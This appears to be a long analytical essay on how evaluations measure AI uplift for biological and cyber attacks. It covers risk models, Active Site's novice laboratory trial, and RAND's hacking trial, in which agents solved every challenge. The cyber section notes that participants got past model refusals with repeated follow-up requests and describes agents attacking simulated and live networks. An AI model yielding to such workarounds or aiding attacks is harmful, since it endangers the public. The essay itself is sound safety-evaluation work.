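Correcting a score is more ambitious than ruling out danger because it requires estimating how far off the test is. One method uses a risk model that divides an attack into steps and multiplies their chances of success, as in the four-step project in the first section. Researchers estimate the chance of success at each step without AI, then ask experts how much that chance would rise if the attacker used an AI model with a given score on a relevant test.

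A risk model like this needs a baseline for every step and a rule for converting scores into probabilities. Tests provide little of either. In the six-step cyberattack scenario from the first section, the benchmark informed only one step. Small errors also compound. If experts overestimate the probability of each of four steps by a factor of 1.3, the estimated chance of overall success is almost three times too high (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). An error that changes the estimates with and without AI by the same factor cancels out of the ratio between them, so these models are probably better at estimating how much AI multiplies a risk than how large the risk is.

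Anthropic used a probabilistic model to connect its planning trial to real danger, but said it wasn't sure how uplift on a test translates to the real world. Researchers could check individual steps with harmless versions of the work. Nobody seems to have checked the final probabilities against real attacks, and there have been too few attacks with biological weapons to do so for them.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

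In their threshold exceedance framework, Gupta and colleagues specify beforehand how large an improvement in people's plans would count as a material gain, rather than calculating the real-world risk. Experts rate each step of a plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. A gain counts as material only if it is statistically significant, covers at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appears both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use the model to revise an earlier plan.

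The framework also requires the plans to look good enough in absolute terms. Gupta and colleagues compare the experts' estimates of success with how often known historical plots got as far. By the lowest of the experts' averages, the radiological plans had a 23% chance of leading to the release of material, above the historical cut-off, and the biological plans had a 7% chance, below it.

The framework measures what people do with a model's help, but nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' percentages remain guesses. The study needed 527 participants and dozens of experts, so few developers could repeat it for every model. Amazon used the result to retrain the model and add filters for radiological material, and the revised model no longer exceeded the criteria. That shows the framework can guide a decision, but not that its cut-offs are right. Gupta and colleagues expect to have to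 recalibrate them as models improve.

The strict criteria also fit badly with the argument that missing a real risk is worse than raising a false alarm. If a real gain has an independent 80% chance of showing up in each of the two comparisons, it will show up in both only 64% of the time. Gupta and colleagues also use the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when a study tests many. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against relying on it here because it can hide real risks. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of their existing plans but not the technical side, and this didn't count as a material gain. The framework is a reasonable way to show that a model helps, but a developer who wanted to show that a model doesn't help would need looser criteria.

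### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio proposes running a few good trials with people and using them to calibrate cheap tests. The idea comes from vaccine research. Once scientists know that a certain level of antibodies goes with protection, they can measure antibodies instead of waiting to see who falls ill. SecureBio calls the equivalent for AI "correlates of uplift", meaning test scores that rise and fall with how much a model helps people in a trial.

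Vaccaro and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. They would fit an equation that predicts the uplift ratio *U* from a model's scores on several benchmarks, *BM₁* to *BMₙ*:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each β is how much the predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one point. In an invented example with a single benchmark, models scoring 30, 50 and 70 gave ratios of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 in trials. The ratio rises by 0.02 per point, so a new model scoring 90 should give a ratio of about 2.4. Developers could then run new trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift crosses a limit.

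The prediction for the new model lies outside the range of the trials, as it usually will, because the newest models matter most. SecureBio acknowledges that usefulness may jump when models pass some level of ability, as happened with programming agents. A straight line through older results would miss the jump. SecureBio therefore also wants trials to record what people asked and where they went wrong. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another did not, a good benchmark should show the same difference.

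So far there is very little data to calibrate with. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies, mostly small, and only five report a ratio. The ratios aren't stable either. Claude Sonnet 3.7's ratio is 2.1 in its own system card but 1.53 in the Opus 4 card, after the consultancy Deloitte revised the marking scheme. That drop is larger than the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 under the new scheme.

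Vaccaro and colleagues offer the method as a proposal, and nobody has validated it. They suggest accepting a safe task as a stand-in if uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the task of concern. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, which is little to base a safety decision on. Researchers also can't measure uplift on the task of concern when it involves a real weapon. Even in their worked example, the task of concern is a written plan. Calibrating a cheap test against a trial can make their results agree, but it won't remove any bias in the trial.

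### Correcting a forecast

A rough correction may be good enough for someone deciding when to act. Suppose (with invented numbers) that models' scores on a test rise by 20 points a year, and a government plans to require safeguards when a model scores 60. Because the test is easier than the real task, a model becomes dangerous only at 80. The government would then require safeguards a year early.

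Now suppose that attackers can get 15 more points out of a model than testers do. A model that testers score at 65 performs at 80 for an attacker, so models become dangerous at a measured score of 65. The two errors mostly cancel, and the alarm comes three months early.

| Invented case | Measured score at which danger arrives | Alarm at 60, scores rising 20 points a year | Alarm at 60, scores rising 40 points a year |
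| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy test only | 80 | 12 months early | 6 months early |
| Easy test, and attackers gain 15 points | 65 | 3 months early | 6 weeks early |

Nobody would know the 80 or the 15 so precisely. If the true danger level could be from 70 to 90, and attackers could gain from 5 to 25 points, danger could arrive at any measured score from 45 to 85. If scores rise 20 points a year, the alarm could come between nine months late and fifteen months early. At 40 points a year, the range halves, to between four and a half months late and seven and a half months early.

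Faster progress also shortens the notice an early alarm gives. If safeguards take six months to build, an alarm three months before the danger leaves them three months late. At double the pace, the same alarm gives only a month and a half of notice, so the safeguards are four and a half months late. To get the full six months, a government would have to set its alarm at a score of 55 in the slower case and 45 in the faster one.

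## Biology: what happened when novices were given AI

During 2025, several research teams gave people with little biology training access to AI models and compared them with people who had only the internet. Some participants answered questions at a computer, others wrote plans, and those in the largest trial worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The models were from roughly the same generation, so the results give a rough idea of how much of the help seen on written tests also appears in laboratory work.

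### Answering questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI. "In silico" means done entirely on a computer. The tasks came from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. People in the AI condition could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Everyone else could search the internet but not use AI.

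Without AI, people got about 5% of the answers right. With it, they got more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues put the gain at 4.16 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label that interval an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success instead of the success rates:

odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure

When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates. Going from 5% to 17% makes people 3.4 times as accurate, so reading the odds ratio of 4.16 as "4.16 times as accurate" slightly exaggerates the gain.

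The gain differed a lot between benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and, as mentioned earlier, 28% with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, above the experts' 31%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5%, higher than the 25.3% for novices with AI.

AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, a design problem with many steps, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the problem, so nobody had to search for it. This suggests that much of a model's value on such tasks may lie in finding the right source. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some of the models refused to answer.

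Novices using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, about twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but 83% of participants with AI tried to check what the models told them. Novices have little to check it against. When participants with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. So a model's score overstates how well a novice does with the same model, even when the novice only has to write down an answer.

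Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. But a few participants had found its questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

The interval is narrow, but the sample is small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who could program, did the longer coding tasks, typically one each. Ten people can answer a lot of questions over two months, but if they happened to be unusually good at using chatbots, more answers from them would not correct for it. Some participants did have experience testing language models.

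### Writing a plan

In other trials, participants wrote plans instead of answering questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) covers two earlier trials of this kind. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain compared with the internet, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND found no significant difference in how workable people's attack plans were with and without a model.

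The ratio of 2.53 from Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, discussed in the previous section, means that people with Claude Opus 4 averaged about 63% of the marks, a gain of 38 percentage points. This is larger than any of the benchmark gains above except on one coding task. But the groups were very small, and Amazon's much larger trial did not confirm a material gain in biology.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

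Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the first large laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier hands-on trials had at most ten participants. This one had 153, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, with no more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

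The tasks were harmless versions of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. After a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants had three core tasks: keep human cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA into a specified design (cloning), and use cells to produce a harmless virus. A final task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included some irrelevant ones. They received no instructions but could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

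Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of people who succeeded at each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

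The clearest difference is in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which weakens the evidence from a result this close to the cut-off. On the other hand, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was statistically significant (80% against 63%). But when people who left early are excluded, random assignment no longer fully ensures that the two groups are comparable.

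More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a mentor or an AI model, even though the task is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. People usually learn from a mentor how to keep a culture sterile and see whether it is healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Cloning, which the internet group found much harder, requires more analysis at a computer than growing cells does.

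### What nine completions can show

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

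The researchers had expected far more people to finish. Based on pilot work, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that a trial of about 150 people has a 90% chance of detecting. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

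The trial is much better evidence against a very large gain. A fivefold gain, the level Anthropic had set for its planning trial, would have meant about 25 completions in the AI group. There were only four, and bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The mid-2025 models therefore gave novices well under a fivefold gain on these tasks within eight weeks.

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated ratio was 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" task of this kind it was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than a planned one.

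The 1.42 ratio applies to one task. It can't be cubed to estimate the ratio for all three tasks (1.42³ ≈ 2.9), the way gains at separate steps were multiplied in the first section's four-step project, because participants could attempt to produce the virus only after they had grown cells. Success was also concentrated in the same people. Almost 7% of the internet group completed all three tasks, compared with the 1% or so expected if the tasks had been independent (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12).

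People with AI also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step is also counted at all the earlier ones. Taking that into account, the researchers estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. The models probably helped a little, mainly by getting people started.

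### What experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their forecasts with what happened.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
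| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

These forecasts are probably the best record of how much well-informed people expected AI to help, given the models' test scores and everything else they knew. The median forecast was 27%, or about 21 completions with AI, so the panel clearly overestimated what novices would achieve with it.

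The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they overestimated how well beginners would do. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the 1.32 that the trial's statistical model later estimated. That 1.3 is the ratio of two median forecasts, which isn't quite the ratio a typical virologist had in mind, and there were only 17 virologists. The rest of the panel predicted the difficulty of the work more accurately than the virologists did, but were less accurate about how much AI would multiply success.

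### Wrong advice from the models

Part of the cloning task required no manual skill. Participants had to work out at a computer which pieces of DNA from a supplied collection would join into the required design. Their results on this part can help test whether the models gave good advice that novices lacked the manual skill to follow.

The original analysis made choosing the right materials look easy. It counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested cloning materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed in the lab.

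Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people used a combination that could not work, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Of the 29 people whose attempt could have succeeded, 12 did. Counting only those 29 raises the apparent success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

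Much of the trouble came from the models' advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models often named wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

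The reanalysis shows that missing manual skill was not the only barrier, but the 41% probably overstates how well novices would have done with correct advice, because the 29 are a selected group. People who spotted a chatbot's bad answer, or asked it better questions, may also have been more careful at the bench. If all 60 people had received correct advice and the other 31 had succeeded as often as the 29, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. If those 31 had succeeded half as often as the 29, there would have been about 18, or 24%.

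Classifying people by their last attempt could also inflate the 41%. A participant might have chosen the right pieces, failed through clumsiness, and therefore switched to the wrong ones. The recount would attribute that failure to a bad choice. People who succeeded had no reason to switch. Even by the new count, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so manual skill, or something else that a correct plan doesn't supply, remained a serious obstacle.

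Measuring uplift requires comparing the AI group with the internet group, whose members had to choose from the same collection without a model. If half of the internet group also chose wrongly, the models did no damage at this step but failed to help where they should have been most useful. If far fewer did, the models misled people who would have managed better without them. The first explanation fits the final success rates somewhat better, since 18% of the internet group and 16% of the AI group completed the cloning task. But similar final rates could also result from a harmful effect at one step and a helpful one at another. The two groups requested correct materials at similar rates under the original, more lenient count, so settling this requires applying the stricter count to both.

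Better advice on cloning might not have changed the main result. If it had doubled the success rate at cloning, with the additional successes spread evenly, about 10% of the AI group would have completed all three core tasks. The trial had only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of roughly that size.

### From 3.4 to 1.4

AI made novices 3.4 times as accurate in the computer trial and perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task in the laboratory trial. Both trials included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Using the first ratio to predict the second would have overestimated it by a factor of about 2.4. The error looks larger when the ratios are expressed as percentage increases, with 240% predicted and about 42% found in the laboratory.

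Both ratios are uncertain, and their 95% intervals overlap slightly. The laboratory interval ends at 2.62. The computer trial's interval starts at 2.63, but it is for an odds ratio. With a baseline success rate of 5%, it corresponds to a ratio of success rates between about 2.4 and 5.3. A real overstatement is still much more likely than none.

The contrast partly disappears when the results are measured in percentage points. AI added about 12 points in the computer trial and 13.5 points to the success rate for growing cells. The ratio for growing cells is only 1.25 because so many people succeeded without AI. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been no higher than 1.8. This doesn't explain the results on the other two core tasks, where fewer than one in five people succeeded without AI, so a much larger ratio was possible. AI raised the success rate by 6 points on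 one of those tasks and lowered it by 2 points on the other.

Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. Questions on the Virology Capabilities Test are deliberately hard to look up, which keeps the internet group's score low and makes AI look more useful. Growing cells, by contrast, is a basic technique that many people have filmed and explained online. An attacker needs both kinds of knowledge, so a test made only of questions that search engines can't answer will overstate uplift on the whole job, even if the job requires no manual skill.

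The problems were also posed differently. On one coding task in the computer trial, which concerned DNA fragments, people with AI scored 78% and people without it scored 17%. In the laboratory, models of the same generation gave novices no visible advantage in choosing pieces of DNA. The participants in the coding task could program and had a precisely stated problem, while the laboratory novices had to work out for themselves what to tell the model. The tasks differ, but the contrast fits the earlier argument that models do better on well-posed questions than on the ones beginners ask.

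The laboratory group also had 156 hours, unlimited attempts and feedback from their own failures, all of which help people without AI catch up. Zhang and colleagues' internet group hardly improved over time, perhaps because they got no feedback when an answer was wrong.

### Errors in the laboratory trial

The 1.4 figure measures uplift under one trial's conditions, which could have made it too low or too high. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

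The trial may understate how much AI helps, because many participants used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI and was not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months.

More effort with the same models might not have helped much, though. On the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more heavily did no better, and neither did people who uploaded more pictures. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

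Other conditions made success easier. Participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into one project. This helped both groups, so it affects their success rates more than the ratio between them. The limits on the internet group bias the comparison more directly. That group could read online forums but couldn't post questions or email anyone. A real attacker without AI might get some help that way, at the risk of attracting attention. Blocking that help lowers the baseline and so overstates the uplift.

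### Whether newer models close the gap

As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the lab. Time and expertise are bigger obstacles than money. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year, and few people know how to run one. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year.

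The closest substitute is the second part of the reanalysis, in which Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the 2025 conversations. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better. This matters for novices, who get much less help than a model could give because they ask the wrong thing. If this improvement holds up in practice, uplift could rise faster than benchmark scores, because the benchmarks always used good questions.

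It still tests advice, not what people do with it. Correct advice on cloning would remove one barrier but leave whatever stopped the 17 people who had a workable plan. Scores on written tests have also kept rising. The Hindustan Times reported that the latest models in early 2026 scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, compared with 43.8% for the best model in mid-2025. The gap between written scores and lab performance will narrow only if novices improve in the lab proportionally more than models improve on these tests.

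After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis appeared, and may have attributed too much of the poor result to a lack of manual skill. They may also have overcorrected for overestimating the effect of AI the first time.

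Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a large effect in the laboratory would change their estimate of real-world risk. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk. These figures are only forecasters' judgements, but they imply that even a good laboratory trial would overstate the proportional increase in real harm.

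None of the laboratory studies tested people with some training. The review suggests that users with university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices, and such users are also closer to the people Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold covers. Half of Active Site's participants were studying or had studied biological subjects, but they had almost no laboratory practice. The researchers found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells.

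A repeat of the same size could easily be inconclusive again. If 7% of people with AI completed the core tasks, that would be five or six people, and nobody could tell that result apart from the one in 2025. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A cheaper option is to rely more on individual tasks and steps that about half of participants complete, because a trial of a given size can more easily detect the same proportional gain on them. Active Site acknowledges that these tasks and steps are less direct stand-ins for making a virus from start to finish.

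## Cyber: novices with chatbots, then agents on the same challenges

Hacking challenges run entirely on computers, so researchers can easily give an old set to a new AI system. Repeating the biology trial would mean finding new volunteers and waiting months while they did the lab work. In 2026, RAND gave AI agents the challenges from an earlier trial, in which chatbots had given people little clear help with hacking, and the agents solved all of them.

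### People with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three "attack chains", each a series of linked challenges that add up to a complete attack. Half of the participants could use leading AI models as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had eight hours.

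AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains in completion rates were not statistically significant.

A trial of this size could easily fail to confirm an 18-point gain. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and AI raised their success rate from 30% to 48% (the split and the baseline are invented). The 95% interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The 13-point gap between the gains of novices and technical participants would be even less certain, and the true gain might be larger for technical participants.

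The harder chains are good evidence that the chatbots did not enable most people to complete those attacks in eight hours. But with success rates near zero in both groups, they can't show whether the chatbots helped people get partway. The separate questions within each chain are better evidence of partial progress. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. A test of only the opening steps would therefore have overstated how much the chatbots helped with a whole attack.

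Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup is statistically significant, and people who finished with AI may differ from people who finished without it.

Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. Active Site gave its biology participants models without the usual filters, but RAND's participants had to work around safeguards. The RAND result is therefore closer to what an ordinary customer could get, and probably understates the help available to someone with an unrestricted model.

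### An agent in place of the chatbot

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it plain instructions with no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks.

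That goes a little beyond the evidence, because researchers ran the agent, and a novice might not notice that a process had hung. Solving each challenge also doesn't show how reliably the agent would do it again. In one case, a model used what a different model had left behind in an earlier attack on the same system. RAND treats this as a warning about partly repaired systems, but the leftover material also made that run easier than a fresh attempt.

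Even so, the change for the harder chains is very large. Unaided people almost never finished them, so if a novice could start an agent and leave it alone, the uplift would nearly equal the agent's own success rate. In the biology studies, novices often did worse with a model than the model did by itself, but a novice with an agent could score almost the same as the agent alone.

### Newer models or a different way of using them

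RAND's later study used newer models and replaced a chatbot that advised a person with an agent that ran its own commands. To separate the effects of these two changes, RAND would also have to run the 2025 models as agents and give the 2026 models to a new group of people as chatbots.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. At a university hacking contest, the researchers gave 41 of the 95 contestants an AI assistant that used Claude models. They also ran autonomous agents with the same models on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 of computation, while the contest lasted 24 hours.

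In the chat records, people mostly relayed messages between the model and the computer. An agent does this for itself, which may explain why the agents did better. People most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and pasted back the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions.

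This comparison holds the models constant, so it is better evidence than RAND's that how they are used matters. But nobody randomly assigned contestants to the assistant, some of the human teams were not in the study, and the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge.

Tang and colleagues also varied the model and the agent software separately. The table compares CyAgent, the software published with the Cybench challenges, to the best-performing software in the contest.

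| Challenges solved, out of 17 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyAgent | 1 | 3 |
| Best-performing software | 3 | 12 |

Compared with the weaker model and software, improving only the model adds two solved challenges, and improving only the software also adds two. Improving both adds eleven. If the same is true of RAND's challenges, most of the gain there came from combining newer models with an agent, and there is no correct way to divide it between the two. The numbers are small, though, and Haiku 3.5 had a lower spending limit than Sonnet 4.5.

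A UK government pilot of AI in cyber defence found that how teams used a model mattered more than which one they chose. The contest results fit that finding if the comparison is limited to strong models, because Haiku 3.5 did poorly with whatever software it was given.

### How a trial with people can understate

RAND's trial may have measured quite accurately how much 2025 chatbots helped novices hack, but it would have been a misleading estimate of how much AI helped them by May 2026, when RAND published it. The best models in the trial dated from about August 2025. If the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it would have grown almost fourfold in the nine months before publication. Agents had also become an easy alternative to chatbots.

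Trials with people are usually considered better evidence than tests of models because they measure what people achieve. But a trial sets how participants will use AI at the start, and it takes much longer to run than a benchmark. If attackers adopt a better way of using AI in the meantime, the trial understates uplift, even with enough participants and a fair control group. Here, a test of the model as an agent would have given a better warning, even though it involved no novices.

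People also differ in how well they use the same assistant. In Tang and colleagues' contest, 85% of participants with little experience of either hacking or AI solved at most one challenge. Among those who knew little about hacking but had used AI for security problems before, 91% solved several. The groups were small, and participants rated their own experience. Still, we may learn little about criminals who use AI daily from a trial that recruits people who are new to it. People with little AI experience also received 91% of the refusals in the contest, and they would presumably get fewer with practice.

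A person can still improve an agent's results. The developers of the contest's best agent later gave it occasional help on the five challenges it had failed. It solved two more, which would have put it in first place. One hint just stopped it from repeatedly trying to open a program that needed a screen. The developers are experts who had already seen the failures, so novices might not manage this, but it suggests that an agent's score alone can understate what a skilled person could do with it.

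### Puzzle scores beside more realistic tests

RAND's challenges were still puzzles with no one defending the target. The easiest way to judge whether puzzle scores predict success in more realistic settings is to test the same model in both. AISI has done this with expert-level CTF tasks and a 32-step simulated company network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares separate tasks with longer scenarios and with attacks on real software and devices. Lin, Jones and colleagues sent agents into a university's working network of about 8,000 machines (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2025). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the CTF scores used here for the three models AISI tested.

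| Model and source | Puzzle score | More realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (AISI) | 52% | 0 of 10 full attacks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (AISI) | 69% | 3 of 10 full attacks |
| GPT-5.5 (AISI) | 71% | 2 of 10 full attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Irregular) | 94% network, 85% finding and using flaws | 27% in scenarios, 15% on real systems |
| GPT-6 Astra (Irregular) | 100% on both | 59% in scenarios, 38% on real systems |
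| Claude Sonnet 4 with CyAgent (Lin and colleagues) | 35% | 23.6 points on the live network |
| GPT-5 with CyAgent (Lin and colleagues) | 46% | 19.4 points on the live network |
| GPT-5 with ARTEMIS (Lin and colleagues) | 49% | 53.2 points on the live network |

(AISI's first report on Mythos Preview gave 73%, the figure used in earlier sections.)

In AISI's and Irregular's results, puzzle scores rank the models roughly correctly but greatly overstate their chance of success in the harder setting. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94% of the separate network tasks but only 15% of the challenges on real systems. These percentages measure success on different kinds of tasks, so the gap between them can't be used to correct scores on other tests.

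Puzzle scores also hid most of the progress between the two models Irregular tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94%, so GPT-6 Astra could improve by at most 6 points. On real systems, where Irregular planted no weaknesses, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Someone relying on the puzzle scores would have overestimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol could succeed on real systems and underestimated how much more dangerous GPT-6 Astra was. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

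### The 32-step range

AISI's range starts after the attacker has got into the network, and the model has to take over the rest. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and their performance was still improving at that limit. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never reached the end.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish 3 runs in 10 (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and about 98% of the time to finish 6 in 10. A test of single steps would need hundreds of attempts to tell two such models apart.

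By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. Chance could easily produce a difference that size with so few attempts. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

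*The Offensive Frontier*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, similarly found that only 1 of 18 models could carry out a complete attack. Many others could find weaknesses, exploit them and gain access, but a score that counted only complete attacks would not show this.

AISI's range is easier to attack than most company networks because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but that it is not yet known whether it can attack well-defended ones.

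### Agents on a working network

Lin and colleagues had ten professional security testers and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network that was in daily use. The network had firewalls, regular software updates and, on the more sensitive machines, intrusion detection software. The researchers scored each finding for technical difficulty and for how much damage an attacker could do with it.

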